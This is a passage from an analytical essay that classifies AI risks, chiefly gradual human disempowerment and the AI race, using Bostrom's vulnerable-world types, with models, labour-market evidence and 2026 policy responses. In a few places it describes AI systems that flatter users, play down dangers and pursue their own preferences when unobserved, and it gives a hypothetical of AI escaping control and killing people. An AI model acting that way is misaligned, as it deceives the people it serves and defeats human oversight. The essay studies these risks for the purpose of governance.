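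It is harder to tell whether the loss comes from a failure to coordinate. Type-2b fits if the insurers, families and cities would keep more decisions for themselves provided that everyone else did too. But they might all go ahead because they wrongly believe they can reverse the change later, and then Type-0 fits better. They might also understand what they are giving up and be glad to do so. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the argument, says it could be a grave mistake to withhold decisions from AI that was more competent and better motivated than people. An analyst who uses the Type-2b label should therefore say which decisions people would regret handing over.

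#### Growth can hide the damage

In the example above, total output rises tenfold whether people end up with 200 units or 50. A test based on world GDP would therefore miss both relative and absolute disempowerment. The other half of Bostrom's main threshold, the death of 15 per cent of humanity, would detect absolute disempowerment only once it had killed that many people.

Bostrom's threshold also covers any destructive event "at least as bad as" those two, so someone could argue that it includes a permanent loss of control over the future. But whether that loss is as bad is a value judgment on which careful people will differ, and a slow change that kills nobody is hard to describe as a destructive event.

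The existential version of the hypothesis fits better because it includes permanent damage to humanity's potential for a valuable future. The analyst still has to explain why the future would be worse. If AI systems used their influence as well as people would have, losing human control might not damage that potential much, unless control is valuable in itself.

#### The harm feeds on itself

Type-2b harms accumulate, but in gradual disempowerment each loss of influence also makes the next one harder to resist. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

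Let *x* be the share of their influence that people have lost. Each year, organisations hand over to AI a fraction *p* of the influence people still have, and people win back a fraction *c* of what they have lost. The loss stops growing when the two amounts are equal:

$$p(1-x) = cx, \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{p}{p+c}$$

Now suppose that people's ability to win influence back shrinks with the influence they have left. The balance becomes

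$$p(1-x) = cx(1-x), \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{p}{c}$$

This balance exists only while *p* is less than *c*. Otherwise people eventually lose everything. The table uses a *c* of 10 per cent.

| Share handed over each year (*p*) | Final loss if people can always respond fully | Final loss if their ability to respond shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23% | 30% |
| 6% | 38% | 60% |
| 12% | 55% | 100% |

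In the last column, doubling the pressure from 6 to 12 per cent turns a serious loss into a total one. The total loss is permanent because people would have no influence left with which to recover, even if *p* then fell to zero. In the middle column, they would recover if *p* fell to zero.

Feedback alone doesn't rule out Type-2b. Bostrom suggests that stronger feedback loops could have made global warming worse, and still uses "worse global warming" as the model case for Type-2b. But those loops operate in the climate and don't take away anyone's vote, whereas handing decisions over to AI could weaken the institutions people would use to change course. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as "non-linear", which is useful information the Type-2b label doesn't include.

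#### Some of the actors are powerful

The insurance company is individually insignificant, as a Type-2b actor should be, but a large government that decides whether AI systems may own property is not, nor is a company whose models run a fifth of the world's offices. Stopping one of these two might noticeably reduce the total damage. They don't fit Type-2a well either, because neither could disempower humanity alone.

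The difference affects how hard the problem looks to solve. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies, and that such a small group could coordinate fairly easily if AI advisers truthfully told them what was coming. Someone who pictured the decision-makers only as millions of insurers and families would miss this possibility.

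Gradual disempowerment could also create a Type-2a vulnerability. Bostrom's example of regimes that kill their own people depends on AI police and robot workers. A country could acquire both through thousands of ordinary decisions to save money. If its rulers then had a reason to kill on a huge scale, the danger would come from a few powerful people, even though a Type-2b process made it possible.

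#### Some of the actors may not be human

Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition assumes human motives, which include guilt and the fear of death as well as self-interest. A claims manager may refuse to cheat a widow even when the company would profit. An AI doing the same job might be more or less scrupulous, depending on its training, and its motives might not resemble any human's.

Incentives could affect AI systems because companies would keep those that performed well and replace the rest. If existing incentives already reward bad outcomes, this selection could produce more of them. But an analyst couldn't assume that an offer of money or a threat of prison would change an AI's behaviour as it changes a person's.

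The change also creates a problem with the definition of Type-2b, which requires the world to be in the default condition. If AI systems made most of the important decisions, the world would arguably have left that condition. Bostrom lists changing the range of motives as a theoretical way to make a vulnerable world safer. In gradual disempowerment, the range changes without anyone having chosen the new motives, so there's no reason to expect the result to be safer.

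The Type-2b label is therefore most accurate while people still run most organisations. A risk register could describe gradual disempowerment as a Type-2b pattern of incentives to replace human workers and decision-makers, with possible existential harm through permanent loss of human influence. It could add that the classification should be reviewed if AI systems begin to control property or public policy on their own behalf. Without these details, the label may mislead readers about the scale of harm and the kind of actor involved.

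### What the other labels capture

The same story looks different under each of the main cause-based labels:

| Label | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Competition pushes well-meaning people to hand over work and decisions, and one company's refusal changes little. | Who gains, and how severe the harm is |
| Misuse | Rulers or owners deliberately use AI to weaken everyone else. | Losses that nobody intended |
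| Accident | People don't foresee the combined effect of their decisions. | Why they might continue after they were warned |
| Misalignment | AI systems knowingly act against the intentions of their developers. | Losses that happen while every system does its job |
| Type-2b | Many people and firms each gain from a small step. | Governments, large companies, feedback and AI motives |

The label "structural" covers the most, since it can include the incentive to automate, the loss of people's ability to object, and the effects that pass between the economy and the state. It also has no minimum level of harm, so it applies whether people end up with 200 units or 50. Grey and Segerie put this kind of risk in their systemic category, alongside mass unemployment, the concentration of power, and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. They point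 out that none of these risks requires any single AI system to behave badly.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies gradual disempowerment as unintentional and involving many agents. In its model, generally capable AI displaces human labour, and people lose autonomy as a result. Most people would welcome such AI for its benefits, so, according to the paper, much of the risk management will probably happen later, in how societies adopt AI and meet people's needs. Labelling the risk an "accident" would direct attention to the AI systems, which may not be faulty.

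Kulveit and colleagues use "misalignment" for economies and governments as well as AI systems. In their sense, an economy is misaligned if it stops producing what people want, even if every AI in it obeys its owner. Shah and colleagues apply the word only to AI systems. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether gradual disempowerment is a misalignment risk.

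*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a more substantial reason to keep the label, arguing that the most convincing versions of the story either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. In one version, the AI does not want to take over, but it flatters its users, plays down long-term dangers and pursues its own preferences when it can get away with it. Companies keep selling it because customers like it. This version needs two labels because better alignment would remove the flattery, while competition explains why companies sell a flattering product.

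### Kasirzadeh's accumulating disruptions

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk is close to gradual disempowerment but ends differently. Smaller harms slowly weaken the systems a society relies on, without people noticing, until a further shock starts a chain of failures and the society collapses.

Kasirzadeh's main scenario is a "perfect storm" called MISTER, after the initials of its parts: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. For example, AI-generated lies might weaken trust in public warnings while job losses strain government budgets. The weakened society might then not survive a cyberattack that a healthy one could have withstood.

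This ending meets Bostrom's threshold more easily, because a collapse would probably kill many people or shrink the economy. But the steps towards it are more varied. A criminal who attacks a power company and a government that spies on its critics both do harm deliberately, while a firm that replaces its staff may only want to cut costs. Type-2b describes the firm reasonably well, but not a whole perfect storm. An analyst would need to classify the parts separately and then explain their interaction, which Bostrom's types don't cover.

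### Would people let it happen?

Many critics doubt that people would lose so much without reacting. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this case against both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh. Jedlička accepts that they improve on stories of sudden takeover by including politics, culture and the economy, but argues that their scenarios include feedback that worsens the process but none that slows it, and treat the public as passive onlookers.

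Jedlička lists several mechanisms that gradual scenarios should include. One is that people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. If customers think a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, workers who blame AI for layoffs may organise against it, even if their employer simply made bad business decisions. English textile workers attacked machinery in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers recently went on strike for rules on the use of AI. The workers now at risk include many skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

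Countries may also take different paths, which is a problem for the claim that disempowerment would be global. Jedlička thinks the European Union's tradition of workers' rights could soften the shock of job losses, and that the Chinese Communist Party could restrict AI more tightly than the American government does. Early choices can be hard to reverse, as with the width of railway tracks, so two countries with the same technology could end up with very different institutions.

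Children or lonely adults might grow attached to AI companions and later defend them politically, while others might resist AI because they feel it restricts their freedom. Jedlička imagines "AI loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, in conflict with people who have lost work or status. The expectation of very advanced AI might cause an upheaval before the technology exists, and so change or prevent its arrival. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

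The criticism is convincing about how smooth the process would be, but less informative about how it would end. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Disempowerment might also continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. In terms of the earlier model, Jedlička argues that *c*, people's ability to win influence back, could be large and could rise suddenly. This would matter only if it happened while people still had enough influence to use that ability.

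Kulveit and colleagues published before this critique, but their paper contains part of an answer. A state that no longer needs its citizens' labour has less to fear from a strike, and AI could help its security forces contain a revolt. AI could also give the state far more influence over culture and behaviour, which might stop people from organising. This answer is stronger for a late stage of disempowerment than an early one, because it doesn't explain why people who still vote, pay taxes and staff the army would wait until they had lost those advantages.

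*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that people would not wait to respond. A sudden takeover might leave no time to act, but a gradual process would let people see what was going wrong and use AI to help fix it. The notes even suggest leaving much of the work until the problem is easier to understand. That would be reasonable if every loss were reversible. But if a loss can become irreversible, as in the last row of the table, waiting for clear evidence is risky because it may arrive only afterward.

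#### Who would own everything?

The economic objection, made in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that people may stop earning wages but would still own capital, such as shares, land and data centres. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. People would still buy most cultural products, so companies would have to make what people wanted. The likely result is an extreme concentration of wealth among humans, which is bad but does not disempower everyone. The notes guess that total disempowerment with well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

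This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose. It is less reassuring for the majority, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. A government that no longer needed most people's work might not tax the owners on their behalf. According to the notes, this is correct, and the mechanisms are much more convincing as an account of how most people could lose power while a few kept it than of how everyone could lose it.

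Ownership may also bring less control than it seems to. An owner who can't follow what an AI does with a fortune has to trust it, and one who insists on checking may earn less than rivals who don't. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about decisions therefore applies to capital too. But the argument holds only if the AI serves the owner imperfectly. If the AI pursues the owner's interests and explains them honestly, it is hard to see why the owner has lost power. Disagreements about gradual disempowerment are often mostly about this point.

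The economist Tyler Cowen raised different doubts in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He asked whether humans had ever been in control, and expected AI to be widely spread, with many human owners and plenty of checks and balances. He also saw no real argument that AI systems would collude against people. This last point does not address the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the loss comes from competition and needs no collusion. But the expectation of checks and balances is a fair challenge, because *p* may stay low if many people own capable AI and can use it to defend their interests.

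In a comment exchange on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one participant wrote that current technical plans were necessary but not sufficient, because even if they succeeded, nobody knew what to do next. Another replied that "corrigibility", at least as they used the word, would solve exactly the problem of gradual disempowerment. Corrigibility roughly means that an AI lets people correct it, but someone would still need the authority and a reason to correct each system. A company with perfectly correctable AI might leave it alone because corrections cost money.

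### Are people taking these steps?

If the argument is right, the economy will come to depend less on human labour, and people will hand over more of their decisions to AI. Researchers have some evidence on both, but none of it measures human influence directly.

#### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, rather than to profits, dividends, rent and interest. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) treats it as a measure of bargaining power between workers and owners, which makes it relevant to whether an economy still depends on people. According to GDN Online, the US share fell from 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.9 per cent in the second, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026) shows a further fall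 in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9 per cent.

These figures are consistent with the argument, but the decline began long before modern AI. The share was 65 per cent in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, and weaker unions and globalisation explain part of the fall since then. Figures for single quarters are also unreliable. For the first quarter of 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab gave 54.1 per cent, but GDN Online later gave 53.7. That difference is half the size of the fall in the following quarter.

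Workers can also become better off while their share of income falls. If output per hour rises by 4 per cent and pay by 2 per cent, labour's share drops by about 2 per cent. This resembles relative disempowerment, but the money that workers don't receive goes to human owners, so labour's share measures how people divide income among themselves. It could fall to 10 per cent without any AI system controlling any income.

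#### Missing jobs

Employment figures are closer to the first step, in which a firm stops needing people. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November 2026 report from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. It found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had mostly held back from hiring rather than laid workers off.

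The shortfall is about 4.5 per cent of the expected number, though its size depends on whether the old trend would have continued. The report's researchers warn that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. They also found that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries with widespread AI use was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021 to 2026 average, while the share in the economy as a whole had hardly changed. This comparison is more direct evidence of AI's effect, but these industries may differ from others in other ways too.

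The report's title, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, refers to gains as well as losses. The Burning Glass Institute says AI is also opening new routes between jobs for people who can reach them. RAISE US exists to help workers adapt to AI, so it is not a neutral observer. Its backers include AI companies, employers, governors and philanthropies, according to the Rockefeller Foundation (2026). RAISE US's work is also an example of the reaction that Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios leave out.

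*You’re (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses records that match employers with their workers to compare combinations of industry and state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, statistically adjusted employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT appeared, mostly because of reduced hiring. This is better evidence than a national trend because it compares more exposed and less exposed workplaces over the same period. But it can't show that those firms need fewer people in total, or that young workers won't find other careers.

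The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's *What is really happening to jobs?* is more cautious. It concludes that AI's effect on overall employment is probably small, though AI may be partly responsible for a difficult job market for new graduates. The two findings are compatible, because people in their early twenties are a small part of the workforce. Together they suggest that some firms have begun to rely less on human work, while the economy as a whole still depends heavily on it. Neither finding measures whether voters or governments have lost influence as a result.

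#### Handing over decisions

A fall in hiring shows that firms need less human work, but the gradual disempowerment argument also requires people to give up decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of this in about 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. It defines "situational disempowerment" as a distorted view of reality, a value judgment that isn't really the user's own, or an action that conflicts with the user's values. Deferring to an AI doesn't by itself count. For example, someone who follows good advice about a tax form isn't disempowered, but someone who lets an assistant decide whether to end a friendship and later regrets it may be.

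Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential for such harm. These conversations were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters, and users tended to rate them more favourably. If people prefer an assistant that takes over their judgment, companies have a reason to sell one and each customer has a reason to keep using it, which is a Type-2b pattern of incentives on a small scale.

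The study covers one company's product, and it measures potential harm in a conversation but can't establish what most users did afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* itself treats gradual disempowerment as a more permanent and widespread change, in which people lose their place in the systems that govern their lives. Evidence of that would have to come from inside organisations. Useful evidence would include how often loan officers overrule an AI's recommendation, whether that rate is falling, and whether officers who often overrule it lose their jobs.

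Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. A lawyer who checks every line might lose clients to one who lets an AI assistant draft and file everything. Both would still count as employed, so this stage might not show up in job statistics.

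## Choosing a response from the classification

Calling an AI race Type-2a, or gradual disempowerment Type-2b, is only useful if the label helps someone choose a response that would reduce the danger. Bostrom lists four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world, meaning to stop a vulnerability from ending in catastrophe:

1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that the world no longer has a large population with the usual human range of them.
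3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing within states.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Stopping invention everywhere is unrealistic, and Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For instance, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. This approach can help with any type of vulnerability, but it only delays catastrophe where protection stays harder than destruction.

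The other three options depend much more on the type:

| Response | Type-1 | Type-2a | Type-2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change motives | Helps little | Helps a lot if a few powerful states change | Helps little |
| Preventive policing | Central | Helps little and may make things worse | Often unnecessary, since states can punish offenders later |
| Global governance | Needed if some states refuse to police | Central | Needed so that enough states regulate |

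None of the three does much for Type-0 vulnerabilities, because well-coordinated people with good motives would still go ahead by mistake. Global governance might help indirectly, by holding back less careful developers while a cautious one finishes its tests.

### Why motives matter most for Type-2a

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose a million willing attackers exist, and the number required could be anywhere from one to a million, with each factor of ten equally likely. Halving the attackers to 500,000 helps only if more than 500,000 are required, and the chance of that is about 5 per cent.

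With Type-2a, a few governments may hold all the dangerous weapons, so changing the attitudes of just two governments could remove most of the danger. This is difficult, but much easier than changing nearly everyone who wants mass destruction. In the earlier Type-2b example, even doubling humanity's restraint would help only in a narrow range of cases. Bostrom adds that the indirect benefit could be larger, because slightly kinder people might also be more willing to support strong institutions.

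### Governing states and policing people

Police can't stop their own government from launching a first strike. Bostrom suspects that stronger control at home could make Type-2a vulnerabilities worse, because the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. But better surveillance might help by making it easier to check that states are complying with an arms treaty.

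A world authority could deal with "safe first strike" directly. It could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect each state as intrusively as necessary, or keep a small arsenal itself in case anyone cheated. Creating the authority is the hard part. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Bostrom estimates that humanity has spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms.

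Bostrom notes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone else would also suffice. But rivals might attack a country to stop it from reaching that position, as they might attack an AI project. Pursuing stability this way could therefore create a Type-2a danger before it removed any existing one.

Type-2b vulnerabilities need less force. In "worse global warming", dangerous emissions take years to build up, so a state can fine polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Nielsen suggests taxing technologies that harm people who neither make nor buy them, and raises the idea of an "AI danger tax" similar to a carbon tax. But he thinks it is hard to set a rate for harms that haven't happened yet.

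A tax can work where an appeal to conscience fails. Suppose a harmful act saves people 5 per cent of their income, and half of humanity would do it for any gain above 1 per cent. Doubling everyone's restraint would not prevent the disaster, but a tax of 4.5 per cent would cut the gain to 0.5 per cent, which is too small to tempt most people.

Enough governments would still have to levy the tax. If a Type-2b disaster requires half the world's people to take part, countries with 30 per cent of the population could refuse without causing it, but countries with 60 per cent probably couldn't. With Type-2a, a single powerful state that refuses to cooperate may be enough to cause the disaster. An agreement with several holdouts might therefore solve a Type-2b problem but be nearly worthless against a Type-2a one.

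Bostrom makes an exception for Type-2b cases like "runaway mob", which spread quickly and are hard to reverse. A state might need much better surveillance to control them, since fines imposed afterwards would come too late.

### What structural and cause-based labels recommend

Classifying risks by cause usually leads people to respond to accidents with better engineering, and to misuse with restricted access or punishment. These responses are often right. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept, for example, that a single company or country can deal with accidental bias in an algorithm.

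They think other risks need shared norms and institutions that change many actors' behaviour together. For these to work, the participants need:

- a sufficiently common definition of the problem;
- agreement on where to draw the line;
- technical means of monitoring that line;
- the political means to punish anyone who crosses it.

Meeting all four items doesn't guarantee success, but the list is still a useful test of a proposal. For example, a pledge to develop AI "responsibly" would fail on the second item, so there would be no need to consider punishment.

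Where states can't yet agree on limits, they can start with confidence-building measures, steps that make each side's actions and intentions easier for the other to understand. Examples include hotlines, advance notice of missile tests and visits by observers. In the earlier strike calculation, these measures mainly reduce *q*, a leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will attack. Suppose striking first is the better choice only if *q* is above 10 per cent, and an unexplained radar signal raises it to 20. A phone call that brings it down to 5 removes the reason to strike, without either side giving up any weapons.

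Such measures are less reliable than limits on weapons because they leave the threshold at 10 per cent, so a leader who stopped believing the other side's explanations would be in the same position as before.

### Two treaties that changed incentives

Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as cases where nations held off a technology's destabilising effects, at least for a while. They argue that such cooperation becomes possible once leaders see that a risk is shared and that even competitors can gain by reducing it. Judging by the two treaties, other conditions seem to matter as well.

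The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty in 1972. It banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles and allowed each side two small defended sites, which the two governments cut to one in 1974. A good enough nationwide defence would have protected a first striker from retaliation. The treaty kept both sides exposed to severe retaliation if they struck first, and it spared them a race to build defences and the extra missiles needed to overwhelm them.

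The agreement was easier because only two governments had to sign and each could check on the other. A nationwide defence needed large radars that took years to build and that satellites could see, and both sides promised not to interfere with the satellites. But either could leave with six months' notice, and in 2002 the United States did, because it wanted defences against missiles from smaller states. No higher authority could make it stay, which is the weakness Bostrom has in mind when he calls for global governance.

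The Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt with CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The incentives resembled Type-2b, since millions of people bought fridges and spray cans and none of them alone made a noticeable difference. But a fairly small number of companies made the chemicals, so governments could limit production without policing every household. Manufacturers also developed substitutes, which made the limits cheaper to meet.

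The protocol changed governments' incentives too. It restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that did not join, so a country gained less by staying out. Poorer countries had more time to comply and later received money to help them. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Enforcement after the fact seems to have worked. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again. The ozone layer could survive a few years of cheating, as Bostrom expects with slow harms. Enforcement after the fact might come too late for a promise not to strike first, because even a few minutes of cheating could be fatal.

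Bostrom counts ozone depletion as a success but thinks the record on global warming gives little reason for confidence about harder problems. The comparison suggests looking for a stage in the supply chain with few actors and a cheap alternative. Millions of firms may hand decisions to AI, but only a few companies supply the most capable models, so a rule for those suppliers would be easier to enforce than a rule for every firm. The cheap alternative is less clear, because firms buy AI to replace expensive human work.

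### What the 2026 measures change

In September 2026, governments and companies tried several responses to the AI race within a few weeks. Each affects different people's incentives.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives the text's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies already take some of these steps or had promised to.

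Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has until the end of December to set up a team to oversee the safety of its models, appoint an outside auditor and publish a schedule for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by the end of January 2027. By then, each company also aims to have independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping its promises.

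None of the deadlines covers when the auditors must finish. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the one-page Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

The Accord probably has the most effect inside each company. A manager who wants to skip a test may have to explain why to an auditor, and directors who have read a warning can't later say they didn't know about it. This could have helped in cases like the Uber crash, where engineers had switched off the emergency brakes.

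The Accord does less to reduce rivalry between companies. The auditors report to the company's own board, so a competitor that can't see the findings has no new reason to believe the company is being careful. The Accord would do more if auditors published what precautions each company takes. They would need to be cautious about publishing a company's progress on capabilities, because public knowledge of capabilities usually made the race more dangerous in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors.

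The Accord begins to meet Zwetsloot and Dafoe's condition of monitoring but has no means of punishment. Its text leaves room for later laws. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a critic quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Pascal reasons that the public bears the harm from developers' unsafe decisions, which is the risk externality in Type-2a.

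#### The waiver request and the lawsuit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September calling for slower AI development. He asked the US government to mediate safety talks between AI companies, or at least to make them possible through a narrow waiver of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day.

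Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. As evidence of earlier coordination, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking the government for regulation.

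Suppose four companies are each considering a six-month delay. A company that delays alone loses $10 billion in business and gains safety it values at only $1 billion, because its rivals carry on. If all four delay, each loses $2 billion and gains safety it values at $5 billion. So no company would delay alone, even though all four would benefit from delaying together.

The waiver would reduce the legal risk of arranging a joint delay, while the lawsuit increases it, even before any ruling. The lawsuit leaves each company free to delay alone, but none of them would choose to do so in the example. If the race is Type-2a, the "individual accountability" that the plaintiffs want is therefore the weaker remedy. It still has some value because some companies do hold back alone. For example, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns the day before the Accord.

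The plaintiffs reasonably worry, though, that companies allowed to discuss safety in private could also use the talks to delay cheaper products or keep out newcomers. A narrow waiver could reduce this danger by limiting what the companies may discuss and requiring a record that regulators can read.

The waiver would allow the companies to agree to slow down, but it would not make them keep the agreement. In the example, a company would do best if the other three delayed and it carried on. The waiver would also provide no auditors. The Accord provides them but includes no agreement to slow down, so the two together would come closer to what a Type-2a race requires.

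A law could go further by binding every developer in the country and fining those that broke it. The plaintiffs appear willing to accept a law, but Trump promised on the day of the signing that the government would not limit AI development. Neither a waiver nor an American law would by itself bind a developer in China.

#### The channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that they also planned a round of talks in November on AI's risks and benefits. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, although China's one-page statement gave few details.

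These are confidence-building measures, and they fit the first-strike problem better than the race. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power network by mistake, the Chinese government could ask about it before assuming that the US government had ordered an attack. But the measures don't require either country to develop AI more slowly.

Trump explained this reluctance by saying that he saw no reason to do anything while the United States was leading. He also described the race as one with a winner, a loser and no second place. A leader who sees it that way won't expect to gain from mutual restraint, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider that expectation necessary for cooperation. Both governments might come to expect a gain if they believed that either side's AI could escape control and harm them both.

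### How a wrong label misleads

Suppose officials in one country decide that the main danger from advanced AI is misuse by a hostile rival. They restrict the rival's access to chips and shorten their own safety tests to build advanced AI first. The rival's officials have reached the same conclusion about the first country, and they hurry too. The first country builds it before the rival does, but the AI escapes control and kills two billion people.

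The officials may have been right about what the rival would do with the technology, but they were wrong to treat misuse as a complete classification. As a result, they chose a response that would work only if their own system was safe, and that made the system less likely to be safe. If they had also recorded Type-2a incentives, they would have had to ask what both countries would accept in return for slowing down, and how each could check on the other.

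In the disempowerment example, a tax office replaces most of its inspectors with AI, which sends thousands of people the wrong bill. An official report classifies these errors as accidents and recommends a more accurate system. The new system makes so few mistakes that ministers let AI decide appeals as well, and eventually propose the tax laws.

Better engineering solved the problem in the report but sped up the one the report had missed. In the simple model of disempowerment, the engineering raised *p*, the share of people's remaining influence that organisations hand over each year. Labelling the risk Type-2b or structural would have prompted other questions, such as how much the office saved with each step and which decisions a panel of citizens should keep even if AI made them more accurately. Some people might still have chosen the accurate system, but they would have done so knowingly.

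### When the remedy becomes part of the danger

The main objection to Bostrom's remedies is that powers strong enough to prevent devastation could also be used to oppress people. He illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI checks the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can call the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world at $140 per person a year would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

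Bostrom chose the Orwellian name deliberately. He acknowledges that despots could use such a system to prevent rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it against people with unusual beliefs or ways of life. A world government would add another danger, because if a harmful ideology or a narrow interest group captured it, no independent country would be left to demonstrate a better way. Bostrom claims only that the possibility of a vulnerable world adds to the case for such powers, not that the benefits outweigh these dangers.

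Bostrom gives two replies to people who would rather wait. First, a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond, far too little time to build a surveillance system or negotiate a world authority. Second, carefully designing a system in calm times might prevent a more brutal one from being started in a panic. The system could stay mostly switched off, and several independent bodies might have to agree before anyone used it. He concedes that even an unused system carries a risk of totalitarianism.

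Nielsen thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept this bargain, in which they escape destruction but live under Big Brother. He suspects there are other ways out. He also asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, meaning a system with very strong guarantees that it protects liberty while detecting catastrophic threats. He finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance has had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. That is a reason to do the research, but he doesn't claim to have a design.

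The objection is strongest for gradual disempowerment, because the state is one of the institutions that may gradually stop serving people. A government that no longer needs people's taxes, labour or military service has less reason to listen to them, and giving it the Panopticon would remove another limit on what it could do. With most other risks, one can at least hope that the state is not part of the problem and will use its new powers to solve it.

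The safeguards would weaken at the same time. In Bostrom's version, human officers watch the recordings, and some might refuse to help arrest peaceful protesters. A government could replace them with AI for the same reason it replaced its tax inspectors. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use works only while those bodies remain independent. A court or parliament that relied on the government's AI for its information might approve everything and sincerely believe it was checking each use.

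Limits on handing over decisions need to come early, while governments still depend on their citizens. Punishing offenders afterwards suits most Type-2b harms, but it is a poor alternative here. If people have already lost the power to change course, nobody may be left who is both willing and able to punish them. Courts, local governments and other countries should share enforcement, since a national government may save money by ignoring the limits.

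Matching the remedy to the type can avoid much of this danger. Bostrom's argument for watching everyone applies mainly to Type-1, where one undetected person might kill millions. Reducing Type-2a risk requires authority over states and a few powerful companies, and inspectors can visit missile bases and large data centres without monitoring people's private conversations.
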